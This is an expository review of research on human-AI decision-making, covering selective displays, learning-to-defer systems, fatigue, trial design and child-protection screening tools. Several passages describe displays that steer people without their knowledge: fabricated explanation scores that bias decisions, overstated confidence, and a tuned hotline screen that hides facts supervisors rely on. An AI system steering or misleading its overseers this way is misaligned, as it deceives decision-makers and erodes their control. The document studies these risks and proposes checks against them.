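They tested this on 1,083 people, each of whom judged 25 invented applicants. Participants knew the role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60 percent of the sales applicants and 40 percent of the communications applicants.

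Suppose type E consists of two engineers, who are both good, and three others, only one of whom is good. Three of the five are good, so the most accurate recommendation is "hire", and someone who follows it gets three right. But participants know that engineers are good. If the algorithm recommends "don't hire" and they override it for the engineers but follow it for the rest, they get four right. If they follow it for everyone, they get only two right. The less accurate recommendation is therefore better only if people override it for more than half of the engineers.

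| Recommendations | What the design assumes about people | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 69.5% |
| Most accurate for all applicants | They always comply | 76.2% |
| The same, but blank for types B and C | They always comply, and choose well when left alone | 78.8% |
| Most accurate for non-engineers | They ignore it for engineers and comply otherwise | 81.6% |
| The same, but blank for types B and C | As above, and they choose well when left alone | 80.1% |

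The algorithm alone would have been right 76 percent of the time, so the last three designs achieved complementarity. In theory the final design should have produced the best results, with up to 96 percent correct. People did slightly better with the simpler one above it, although the difference could be chance. Of the 961 participants who got recommendations, 376 answered at least one question about their algorithm wrongly. The advantages were clearer among those who had understood their algorithm.

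This is good evidence that the most accurate recommendation can be the wrong one to show. Applying this in practice is harder, because the designer has to know how the facts only the person has relate to the facts in the model. McLaughlin and Spiess had that information because they invented the applicants. A county that knew as much about what callers tell its screeners would probably put those facts into the model.

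Driver assistance raises a similar problem, since a driver may accelerate less than the system advises. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) describes the response as P(a | r, x), the probability of action a after recommendation r in situation x. This allows for partial compliance, but someone still has to estimate the probability.

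Leaving the recommendation blank raises the question of when to show anything. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, measure people's error rate on similar cases with and without the support information, and show the information where it reduces errors most. The method assumes that the next user will respond like the average past one. In two user studies, it sometimes did better than letting people choose when to see the information, and sometimes only as well. A follow-up calculation suggests that it did not always do better partly because people may follow advice less when it appears unasked than when they request it.

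### Choosing which facts to highlight

A display can leave out the prediction and instead highlight a few facts in the record. Guo and Spiess (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* that this gives people context to combine with their private knowledge, and that every highlighted fact is true and can be checked.

How well a selective display works depends on how people interpret the selection. Suppose the software can show one of two yes-or-no facts, and shows the first when the two match and the second when they differ. A reader who knows this rule, whom Guo and Spiess call *sophisticated*, learns both facts from one. A *naive* reader takes the fact at face value and learns nothing about the other. Guo and Spiess prove that a display designed for one kind of reader can, when shown to the other kind, be arbitrarily worse than the best display for that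 kind. Finding the best display for sophisticated readers is NP-hard, even when it shows only one fact. They recommend designing for naive readers, which is easier to compute and gives simpler rules.

A simulation compared ways of choosing which facts to show about 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis area, each described by 43 facts besides the price. The simulated reader had to estimate the market value and fill in the facts not shown. On a scale where showing nothing gives an error of 1, showing the same ten facts for every home gave an error of 0.385. Choosing ten facts separately for each home cut the error to 0.160, lower than the 0.236 from showing all 43.

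Guo and Spiess explain the last result by saying that weakly related facts add noise to the reader's estimate. Another reason is that the algorithm scored each fact by how far it would reduce the error for that particular home, and the error included the distance from the home's recorded market value. The algorithm could not show that value, but it could pick facts that led a naive reader towards it. A working system wouldn't have the true value and would have to use a prediction, so it would choose true facts that lead the reader to the model's own answer. No real people took part in the simulation, so it doesn't show whether they would notice being led this way.

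### When a display steers

The argument for these designs is that a picture or a set of facts leaves the person to reach her own conclusion. The loan workers said they relied on the data, which supports this argument. But in the first round of that experiment, the faces had random expressions, and people followed them anyway and did worse than with no face.

The hints about AI-written text did not state a verdict, but 81.4 percent of the trained hints for AI texts pointed to features that suggest AI authorship, compared with less than 40 percent for the other methods. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from an implied verdict. That is useful when the hint is right, but a reader who thinks she has only been told where to look has less reason to doubt the verdict it implies.

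Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, showed that the same stand-in can be used to improve people's decisions or to bias them. They fitted one for each of four tasks, using about 4,000 decisions in all, and used it to rewrite the scores presented as showing how much each fact had contributed to the AI's recommendation. They generated the new scores from random numbers, without querying the AI. Accuracy rose in three of the four tasks when the scores were designed to improve decisions. When they were designed to encourage a bias, such as judging Black defendants more likely to reoffend, decisions became significantly less fair in three tasks. People rated the invented explanations as no less transparent or useful than the real ones.

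Overstating an AI's confidence, even with good intentions, can lead people to give too little weight to what they know. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people's final answers improved when the AI appeared more confident than it was. Overstated confidence would help radiologists who give the AI too little weight. But suppose the AI's true confidence is 80 percent, the screen shows 95 percent, and a doctor learns a fact that is four times as likely if the AI is wrong as if it is right. Combining that fact correctly with the true figure lowers the probability that the AI is right to 50 percent, while combining it with the displayed figure lowers it only to 83 percent. The distortion does the most harm to people who combine evidence well and have information the AI lacks.

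A less directive display does not reliably protect judgement either. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 critical-care physicians difficult cases and an AI that was often wrong about them. Physicians chose a treatment that an expert panel rated as optimal 56.3 percent of the time when shown one recommended treatment, 47.9 percent when shown two or three options to consider, 42.9 percent when shown options to avoid, and 47.1 percent when unaided. Only the difference between showing one recommendation and showing options to avoid was statistically significant. Always accepting the single recommendation would have led to an optimal choice 31.8 percent of the time. When that recommendation was poor, physicians often adjusted it by choosing a little more or less fluid or medication, and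 the adjusted plans were usually better.

The training loss poses the more serious threat to a person's control. Suppose a county trains its hotline display to make supervisors' decisions match later removals. The stand-in for the supervisors learns that they tend to spare a family another investigation when the screen shows a recent one. If a child in a spared family is later removed, that counts as an error, so training would make the recent investigation less prominent or replace it with facts that prompt supervisors to investigate. The supervisor would still make the final decision on every report, but she would gradually see less of the information that gives her reason to use that authority. The display would change her decisions without her knowledge, whereas a deferral system would only send her fewer cases.

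Hilgard and colleagues acknowledge the danger, comparing their method to persuasive technology, whose goals may be poor substitutes for the user's or even opposed to them. They add that a system must learn people's biases before it can correct them, and that those biases are sensitive information. Building a stand-in would require the same records that help a reviewer detect double counting, so an organisation should control who can use them and for what.

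### What a designer can check

For the most direct test, the county could choose half of a set of past reports at random and add a caller's remark that a violent former partner has moved back in. Half the screeners would see the tuned display and half a plain one. Suppose the remark raises the share of reports they investigate from 40 to 70 percent with the plain display, but only from 40 to 50 percent with the tuned one. The tuned display would then have suppressed two-thirds of the screeners' response to a fact it was not built for. Detecting a difference that large with 80 percent probability would take about 740 independent judgements, and more if each screener judges many reports.

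The same test works for values. If the planted fact is a recent investigation, the county can ask supervisors for both a prediction and a decision. If a tuned display does not change their predictions but leads them to spare fewer families, it has overridden a value the county wanted them to weigh.

Hilgard and colleagues used another check that is easy to copy. They shuffled the faces among loans for which the stand-in predicted the same decision. Accuracy fell, so the faces conveyed more than a yes-or-no recommendation. If shuffling had made no difference, the display would have been only a recommendation, and honesty would have required presenting it as one.

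A designer can also show some people a display tuned towards the wrong answer on cases with known outcomes, and count how many notice the error. Asking them whether the display was clear or trustworthy would not be an adequate test, given the ratings in Li and Yin's experiments. After launch, records can show whether people still use information the algorithm lacks. *Discretion in the Loop* examined this among college advisers without assuming that they decided rationally.

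Some protection has to come from the design. The full record should stay one click away, in an order that training cannot change, and people should know what goal the display is designed to serve. Always showing certain facts would also help. If the county has decided that supervisors may weigh a recent investigation, the investigation's date should appear on every screen, whatever the stand-in predicts they will do with it.

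## Testing the whole partnership and its assumptions about people

A display tuned to a stand-in helps only if real people respond as the stand-in does. Other systems also depend on assumptions about how people will behave, whether or not their designers write them down. These assumptions are the system's *human model*. A pilot study can test most of them before the system affects anyone.

| System | What it assumes about people | Pilot test |
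|---|---|---|
| Deferral | Their skill stays constant | Compare accuracy early and late in a shift, and from month to month |
| Deferral | They decide a case the same way however it reaches them | Show the same cases to randomly chosen people with and without the message that the model deferred |
| Deferral | Every expert has labelled every training case | Hide some real answers and check how well the training method fills them in |
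| Deferral | The mix of cases they receive does not change their judgement | Give random groups different mixes and count the errors on each type of case |
| Advice | They know when to follow it and count shared evidence once | Record judgements before and after the advice |
| Strict short list | Removing wrong answers never makes the right one harder to pick (monotonicity) | Vary the length of the list at random, for easy and hard cases |
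| Merging formula | Their errors are independent of the model's, or overlap by a known amount | Collect both judgements separately on cases with known answers, and repeat after each model upgrade |
| Tuned display | They respond as the stand-in predicts, and go on doing so | Test the finished display on new people, and again some weeks later |

The assumptions behind deferral are easy to miss because designers often test deferral systems on stored answers. Whenever the rejector would have passed a case on, they use the answer an expert once gave for that case. These tests don't measure how fatigue or messages from the software might change the expert's answers.

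### Skill that changes during the day

Mou and colleagues cite a 2020 workshop study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. Specificity, the share of healthy women the readers correctly cleared, fell from 82.74 percent in the early morning to 71.70 percent in the late morning, or about 110 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women.

The changes in routine work look smaller, and they do not all go the same way. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings from Norway's breast-screening programme. Between the tenth and the 150th mammogram in a sitting, radiologists raised fewer false alarms (specificity rose from 94.8 to 95.9 percent) but missed more cancers (the share they flagged fell from 88.6 to 85.9 percent). *Fatigue in radiology*, a 2019 review, describes a study of ten trainees on long shifts. Of the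 reports they wrote in the last two hours, 2 percent differed in a major way from the final reading, compared with 1 percent of earlier reports.

A hospital has to measure how its own staff's performance changes over a shift, counting false alarms and misses separately. It would need about 220 early-shift cases and 220 late-shift cases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 88 to 78 percent.

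In the 1,000-case example, the model decides 600 cases, the expert decides 400, and the system gets 90.9 percent right. A fall of that size would lower the expert's accuracy on the 300 middling cases from 88 to 78 percent, so she would get 234 of them right instead of 264. The system's total would then be 570 + 234 + 75 = 879, or 87.9 percent. A rejector that detected the change would leave those 300 cases to the model, which would get 240 right and bring the total to 885. Better routing would therefore recover only six of the 30 lost correct answers. Recovering the other 24 would require the expert to regain her accuracy, so the hospital should probably try breaks and shorter shifts before new software.

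Mou and colleagues built a rejector that allows for such changes. It follows the usual optimal rule, except that the expert's chance of being right, P_t(M_t = Y | X = x), depends on the time t. One version learns a separate deferral score for each position in a session. Another uses a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from case to case and receives as input whether the expert's last checked answer was right.

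The researchers tested both on simulated experts, some of whom followed the accuracy curves of three real people who had labelled photographs. The recurrent version was right 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more often than a system that ignored time. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed 200 actual answers from each of the three people, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. Withholding all feedback about the expert's answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Most of the gain therefore came from information about how experts' accuracy usually changes over a session, and a hospital might get much of it from a simple table of accuracy by hour.

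Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, add that deferral itself tires the expert. Their simulated expert improves during a short warm-up and then declines according to

accuracy = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp[k(ρ − ρ̄L)]).

Here ρ is the number of cases she has handled in a session of L cases, w_peak and w_base are her best and worst accuracy, k sets how steeply her accuracy falls, and ρ̄ is the point in the session at which it is halfway from w_peak to w_base. With one of their settings and a session of 100 cases, she is right 96 percent of the time after 20 cases and 73 percent after 60.

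Only deferred cases count towards ρ, so sending her an easy case now makes her less accurate on a hard one later. Zhang and colleagues train the rejector by trial and error on whole simulated sessions, with limits on how many cases it may defer. Their method was more accurate than earlier ones when the model kept the same share of cases. But the experts were simulated and did not recover within a session. Neither team has tried its method on working clinicians.

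Staff also come and go, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system for that setting. The system learns only whether the decision-maker it chose was right, so it must sometimes try others at random. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the system's total shortfall against the best fixed rule grows no faster than T^(2/3) over T cases. The bound on the shortfall per case therefore halves each time the number of cases grows eightfold. In medicine, however, each random try may mean a worse decision for a patient. The cases can change too, as they do in fraud detection. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, Alves and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraud-detection system that switches between deferral policies according to an estimate of the uncertainty caused by a lack of relevant data.

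A rejector that tracks recent results also penalises discretion sooner. If it counts a hotline supervisor's decisions to spare families as errors, it could start sending her fewer reports that same afternoon, before the next retraining. Mou and colleagues warn that taking cases away from people can reduce oversight, and they want experts to be able to override the system. They also want organisations to use records of experts' accuracy only for routing, because managers could otherwise use them to monitor staff.

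### Telling people that the model deferred

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. A model had deferred on all 80 images each person judged, and the researchers chose the images so that its guesses were right half the time. Each image came with a message that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, both, or neither.

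People were right 58.4 percent of the time when they were told nothing and 61.9 percent when they were told only that the model had deferred. The researchers suggest that the message led people to expect a hard image and concentrate more, but they did not measure effort. Showing people the model's prediction lowered their accuracy. Seeing only the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points on images the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on images the model got wrong.

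People also tended to do worse on the images that the model got wrong, so they were less sure of themselves when its prediction was misleading. Bondi and colleagues doubt that these results will hold for other tasks. They argue more generally that a designer cannot assume people will do as well on deferred cases as they did before the system existed.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer experiment that found a less welcome effect. The researchers gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure, who could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these, or none. For each disease, clinicians decided whether to give the standard treatment. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the system replaced every wrong prediction,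 and a few right ones, with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only decisions where the system had a prediction to hide.

| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The predictions, nearly all wrong | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| The message that the model deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

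Hiding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to their original level, but clinicians still missed more of the needed ones. They may have taken the message to mean that the patient did not have the disease, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Or the diseases for which they did see a prediction may have come to mind more easily.

The order of the cases may also explain part of the result. The cases without AI always came first, and both groups missed about the same number of treatments afterwards, so clinicians may have become less thorough. A pilot should include people who work without the AI throughout.

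Measuring only accuracy would have hidden most of this, because the drop from 62 to 55 percent was not statistically significant, while the rise in missed treatments was. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missing a treatment may do more harm here than giving an unneeded one. Missed treatments rose 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and two points among those who had, which suggests practice might help. However, the researchers did not test that difference for significance, and the experienced group also contained more physicians and older people.

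### Experts who have labelled only some cases

The standard method for training a rejector for several experts requires every expert's answer to every case. A hospital with 50,000 scans and five radiologists would need 250,000 readings, or more than 2,000 hours of work at half a minute each. Mozannar and Sontag filled in missing answers for a single expert, and newer methods fill them in for several.

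Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, estimate each missing answer from a model of the expert who would have given it. They then retrain the expert models and the rejector on the real and estimated answers together, and repeat both steps. They also limit each expert's share of the cases, because otherwise the most accurate radiologist gets the most work, which may make her less accurate. They cite a radiologist who made a misdiagnosis on a day when he read 162 cases, compared with a usual load of about 50.

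Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, start with even fewer answers. They train one network on many experts to predict, from a handful of a person's past decisions, where that person will be right, and use its predictions to fill in the remaining answers. As the number of real answers grew, the resulting system quickly came close to the performance of one trained on all of them. But all ten experts were simulated. In the tests with ten classes of image, each expert was always right about eight classes and always wrong about the other two. Such a simple pattern can be learned from few examples, and a real doctor's mistakes are unlikely to be so regular.

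Nguyen and colleagues used real experts' answers for some tests, but they removed answers at random, which made the tests easier than real hospital conditions. A senior radiologist may have read mainly the scans that her colleagues found difficult. Her record then contains few ordinary scans, so a method has little basis for filling in her answers on them. The hospital could ask every expert to read the same random sample. Estimating an accuracy of about 88 percent to within five percentage points takes roughly 160 cases of each kind per expert.

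Even a complete set of labels can understate how accurate an expert will be when she has side information. An expert who labels stored scans cannot question the patient, so her answers may be less accurate than the decisions she would make on the ward. A rejector trained on those answers would defer to her too rarely. To check for this, the hospital can compare her accuracy on stored cases with her accuracy on similar live ones.

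### Deferred cases that are mostly alike

A rejector can also change people's judgement through the mix of cases it sends them. In *Too Much of the Same* (August 2026), Pesenti, Teso and colleagues began by examining which cases deferral systems pass on. In one chest X-ray dataset, about 3 percent of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When three standard methods deferred a tenth of all cases, they passed on between 38 and 48 percent of the images with the condition. The researchers then removed most examples of one class from the training data for other tasks. With galaxy photographs, that class's share of the deferred cases rose from about half to about 90 percent under two of the methods.

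They then asked 226 people to sort 150 galaxy photographs into smooth and non-smooth ones, without telling them the mix or whether their answers were right. People were right about 72 percent of the smooth galaxies when half the photographs were smooth, but only 62 percent when nine in ten were. Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies likewise fell when most of the photographs were non-smooth. Overall accuracy was 75 percent with the even mix and 65 or 66 percent with the uneven ones. The main statistical test showed no general difference between the three groups, probably because it gave both classes equal weight. People with an uneven mix did no worse when the classes were weighted equally, but most of their photographs came from the class they judged badly.

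A likely explanation is that people expect a fairly even mix. After answering "smooth" many times in a row, they doubt themselves and call a smooth galaxy "non-smooth". In the uneven groups, switches were more often wrong after longer runs of the same answer. Pesenti and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. Researchers studying airport screening and mammography describe the opposite error, in which people miss things because they are rare. A pilot test therefore has to count errors separately for common and rare cases.

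The X-ray figures suggest that mixes as uneven as nine to one in favour of the rare condition will be unusual unless the training data has a serious gap. If collapsed lungs are as rare in use as in training, they would make up only about 12 to 16 percent of the deferred scans. Missing rare cases might then be the greater danger. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the mix may be uneven. Adding a random sample of the cases the model kept would also change the mix, but nobody in this study tried either remedy.

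If the rejector mainly sends a hotline supervisor reports about one neighbourhood, and most of them turn out to be unfounded, she may gradually start dismissing reports from there too quickly. The galaxy experiment cannot show whether this happens, because participants got no feedback and their accuracy did not change over the session. To find out, the county would have to follow her decisions for months, using a random sample of reports from every neighbourhood.

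### A trial with three arms

To find out whether the partnership works, an organisation needs a trial with three arms: the person alone, the machine alone, and the two together. Testing each assumption separately is not enough, because several small failures can add up. Comparing the pair with the person alone shows what the organisation gains from the tool, and comparing it with the machine alone shows what the person adds. The partnership is complementary if the pair does better than either the person or the machine alone.

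The trial should randomly assign incoming cases to arms that run at the same time. People in the combined arm should use the finished system, with its real messages and a normal workload. Analysts can often evaluate the machine alone without assigning it separate cases, by scoring its recommendations on cases from the other arms. This does not work when the decision hides or changes the outcome, as in bail decisions.

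People in a trial also need their usual sources of information. Hotline screeners learn what the model lacks from the telephone call. If a trial gave them written summaries instead, the machine might do better only because the screeners had lost that information. If live cases are too risky, recordings of past calls would be a better substitute than summaries.

Such trials have to be large. In the 1,000-case example, the expert alone is right 87.9 percent of the time and the full system 90.9 percent. Detecting that difference with 80 percent probability takes about 1,650 cases in each arm. It takes more if only a few experts read them all, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

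### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of scores. On average, the combination did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23, with a 95 percent interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

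The result depended mainly on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when the people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One team ran the same experiment on different tasks, which makes the contrast easy to see.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
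| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. The results also depended on the kind of task. When people chose between set options, human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). For creating content, the average effect was positive but could be due to chance (g = 0.19). Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

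These results mainly concern advice, because a person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The comparison also slightly disadvantages the combination. Chance helps decide which party scores higher in an experiment, so the better of the two scores tends to overstate that party's real ability. The average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular system, since results varied enormously. The pattern by relative skill is more useful, and it is discouraging for advice. AI has improved greatly since 2023, so a person who makes the final decision would now be expected to lower measured accuracy on more tasks.

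A later reanalysis suggests that many of the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers that reported these experiments. The typical study had one session and 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten papers included feedback. When people got both feedback and explanations of the AI's output, the person and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone (g = 0.30), though the interval included zero. When people got explanations but no feedback, the combination clearly did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.31). Explanations may help only when people can find out how often the AI is right.

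The evidence for feedback is weak. No study in the collection compared people with and without it, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. The figure of 0.30 also comes from only 24 of the 370 results. An organisation could test whether feedback helps in its own system by giving it to a random half of the people in the combined arm and reporting later cases separately from early ones.

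### Scoring overrides made for other reasons

Vaccaro and colleagues qualify their conclusion with "if we consider only the performance dimensions the researchers studied". This limit matters a great deal when people are there to protect something the model omits, because how a trial scores decisions can determine who performs best.

Suppose the hotline tool recommends investigating 40 families that the county investigated in the past three months without finding anything. Supervisors dismiss all 40 reports to spare the families a second investigation. Courts later remove a child from each of ten of these families. The overrides prevented 30 needless investigations but missed the ten families from which a child was later removed.

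| How the county counts errors | Total for following the tool | Total for the overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Every error counts as 1 | 30 | 10 |
| A missed removal counts as 5 | 30 | 50 |
| The same, and a repeated needless investigation counts as 2 | 60 | 50 |

Plain accuracy favours the supervisors, but only because most of the families had no later removal, and that is unrelated to why the supervisors intervened. Giving more weight to missed removals favours the tool. Only the last line includes the burden that the supervisors were trying to prevent, and which side it favours depends on how heavily the county weighs that burden. The county should set these weights before the trial, because afterwards it could choose weights that justify whatever its staff did.

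The trial also has to record why people override. Asking for a prediction and a decision separately shows that a supervisor departed from her own forecast, but not what for. At the moment of the override, before anyone knows the outcome, the software can ask her to choose one of four reasons and add a line of detail:

- a fact that the model lacks
- a different reading of the same facts
- a value that the objective omits
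- a suspected fault in the data

The right check depends on the reason supervisors give. If they cite a new fact or read the same facts differently, analysts can compare their predictions with the tool's on those cases. If they suspect faulty data, someone can look up the original record. If they cite a value the tool omits, the county should check that the stated circumstance was real and that supervisors give it the same weight for every family, since accuracy is the wrong test for a value. If supervisors spare recently investigated families in rich neighbourhoods twice as often as similar families in poor ones, the stated reason does not explain their decisions.

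People may give whichever reason sounds best, so the county should also measure the omitted outcome directly. It can count repeated investigations that found nothing, compare investigation rates between groups of families, and ask a random sample of families how the investigation affected them. It should do this across all cases in the trial, not only the overrides. Because the trial assigned reports to arms at random, a difference between the arms in repeated investigations is evidence of what the supervisors changed, even if their stated reasons are unreliable. To assess the machine alone, the county can count the repeated investigations that the machine's recommendations would have caused.

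## Whether people correct wrong and unfair recommendations in practice

Some of the best evidence on overrides outside the laboratory comes from child-protection screening. Several teams have studied the Allegheny tool using county records, and a randomised trial has tested a similar tool in Colorado. Screeners in both places corrected some of the model's errors. In two experiments on hiring and lending, people did much less to correct a biased AI.

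### Scores that were wrong by accident

The first version of the Allegheny tool scored each child's risk of being reported again and of being removed from home, and the screener saw only the highest score in the household. If any child's removal score was 18 or more out of 20, the software marked the report a "mandatory screen-in". Supervisors could still approve a dismissal, and often did.

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the database fault that had returned zeros. They compared screeners' decisions up to December 2017 with scores recalculated from correct inputs, leaving out reports that the county was legally required to investigate.

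When a score was wrong, screeners often departed from it in the right direction. Among reports shown with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. They investigated 66 percent of all reports marked mandatory, but only 57 percent of those marked mandatory by mistake. Investigators reached similar conclusions without seeing the score. In the same score range, more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low later received services, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families.

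Screeners did not ignore the tool entirely, although doing so would also have made their decisions match the correct scores better than the wrong ones. Before the tool existed, they investigated 58 percent of the reports that would have qualified for the mandatory mark. Afterwards they investigated 71 percent, while the overall rate stayed at about 45 percent. However, screeners were about as likely to investigate reports that qualified for the mark when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when it was right. If the mark itself had caused the rise, the reports that wrongly lacked it should have been investigated less often. The tool may have changed how screeners read the records as well as how they used the score, but the study cannot show this.

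Screeners were better at noticing when a score was too low than when it was too high. Except at the very top of the scale, they investigated families whose scores were too high about as often as families whose scores were correct. Screeners therefore gave little protection to a family that should have scored 8 but was shown as 13.

It is also unclear how much the screeners' corrections depended on information beyond the score. The screeners had information from the call and could also open the records that the software had misread, which they had learned to read before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. They also note that the tool showed only a score, not its inputs. Showing the inputs might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded screeners that they did not need to check the records themselves.

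### What would happen without the person

A model can be unfair even when its inputs are correct. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares what workers using the Allegheny tool decided between August 2016 and May 2018 with what the tool would have decided alone. It assumes that the tool would have selected for investigation every report scoring 15 or more, the range the software labelled high risk.

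After the county sent them corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. Following the tool alone would have meant investigating 68 percent of Black children and 50 percent of white children, a gap of about 18 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 50 percent of Black children and 43 percent of white children, a gap of about seven points.

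The correction weakened the comparison in one respect. The researchers had chosen a cutoff of 15 partly because it would have produced about as many investigations as the workers actually made, but this was no longer true in the corrected data. The published counts imply that following the tool would have led to investigations of 59 percent of these children, while the workers investigated 47 percent, and a lower overall rate can shrink a gap by itself. The conclusion probably still holds. Investigating only the children with a mandatory mark would have covered 27 percent of the group and still left a gap of nearly 12 points. The original analysis also found a wider gap for the tool than for the workers at every cutoff from 10 to 20.

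In the original paper, the tool alone was right for 51.0 percent of children and the workers for 46.5 percent. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4 percent for the tool and 50.4 percent for the workers, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate. They add that the workers were not trying to predict the outcomes the tool predicts, so a test against those outcomes does not measure how well the workers did what they were trying to do.

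The team watched and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in 2021 to find out how workers had narrowed the gap. Nine of the 13 said the tool scored families too high if they had long records with public agencies and too low if they had few records. One report scored 20, but the child was already in custody, so the screener saw no use in an investigation. Another screener described families whose scores stayed high after an investigation had just found nothing wrong. GroupLens' blog post about the study describes a worker who searched old criminal and medical records only for signs of drug use and did not hold the rest against the parents.

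Black families appear in such records more often than white families do, so discounting the records narrows the racial gap even if nobody intends it. One supervisor called the result "not the intention, just the outcome". Five screeners did think about race, but to allow for bias in who gets reported. These accounts are plausible, but they are weak evidence of what narrowed the gap, because the interviews took place at least three years after the decisions and the researchers had shown the workers the racial figures before asking about them.

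### What would happen without the tool

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares the county's decisions before and after it began using the tool. The study covers 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 in which screeners had a choice. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they helped build the tool.

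Before the county adopted the tool, it investigated reports involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports involving only white children. The gap fell by 3.3 points afterwards. Among the highest-scoring reports, where the mandatory default usually applied, the gap fell by 6.0 points, or about two-thirds. The gap in how often courts removed a child within three months also shrank, by 1.7 to 1.9 points depending on the method.

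A before-and-after comparison can also reflect other changes that happened at the same time. Rittenhouse and colleagues found no sign that the gap was already closing before the launch, and the effect was concentrated where the default applied, which also suggests that the tool caused it. But in the yearly figures, the overall gap fell sharply in the year of launch and then widened again, and only the fall among high-risk reports lasted.

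The corrected data from Stapleton and colleagues show how this result and Cheng's can both be true, even though workers reduced the tool's disparity in one study and the tool reduced the workers' disparity in the other.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
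| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Cheng and colleagues compare workers who had the tool with the tool alone, which shows what the county gains by keeping a person. Rittenhouse and colleagues instead measure the gain from adding a model, by comparing workers with and without the tool. The fall in this table is only 0.7 points, compared with 3.3 in the later study. The table counts children instead of reports, starts in 2015 instead of 2010, and does not adjust for changes in the kinds of report that came in.

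### How an unequal tool can narrow a gap

Advice that is more unequal than the workers' own decisions can make those decisions more equal, because a default has the most effect where people were deciding similar cases differently.

Suppose the tool marks 40 percent of reports about Black children and 20 percent of reports about white children. Before the tool is introduced, screeners investigate 70 percent of the Black families it would have marked, 50 percent of the white families it would have marked, and 40 percent of everyone else. They therefore investigate 52 percent of Black families and 42 percent of white families. The default then raises the investigation rate for marked families to 75 percent in both groups, which brings the overall rates to 54 and 47 percent. The gap falls from ten points to seven, even though the tool marks reports about Black children at a rate 20 points higher.

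In this example the gap closes because the county investigates more white families, and no Black family is spared an investigation. The Allegheny results look partly like this. Rittenhouse and colleagues count a dismissed report as a mistake if a court removes a child within six months. Such mistakes fell by 22 percent for white children and 11 percent for Black children, and they interpret this as a sign that the tool disproportionately added high-risk white families to those investigated. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much an investigation helps a child and how much it burdens a family, and the racial gap measures neither. Counting mistakes this way also assumes that removals are a fair record of harm. If courts remove Black children too readily, a dismissed report about a Black family is more likely to count as a mistake.

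In the mathematics-score experiment by Gillis and co-authors, people's ratings still showed a gap between men and women when the advice ignored gender.

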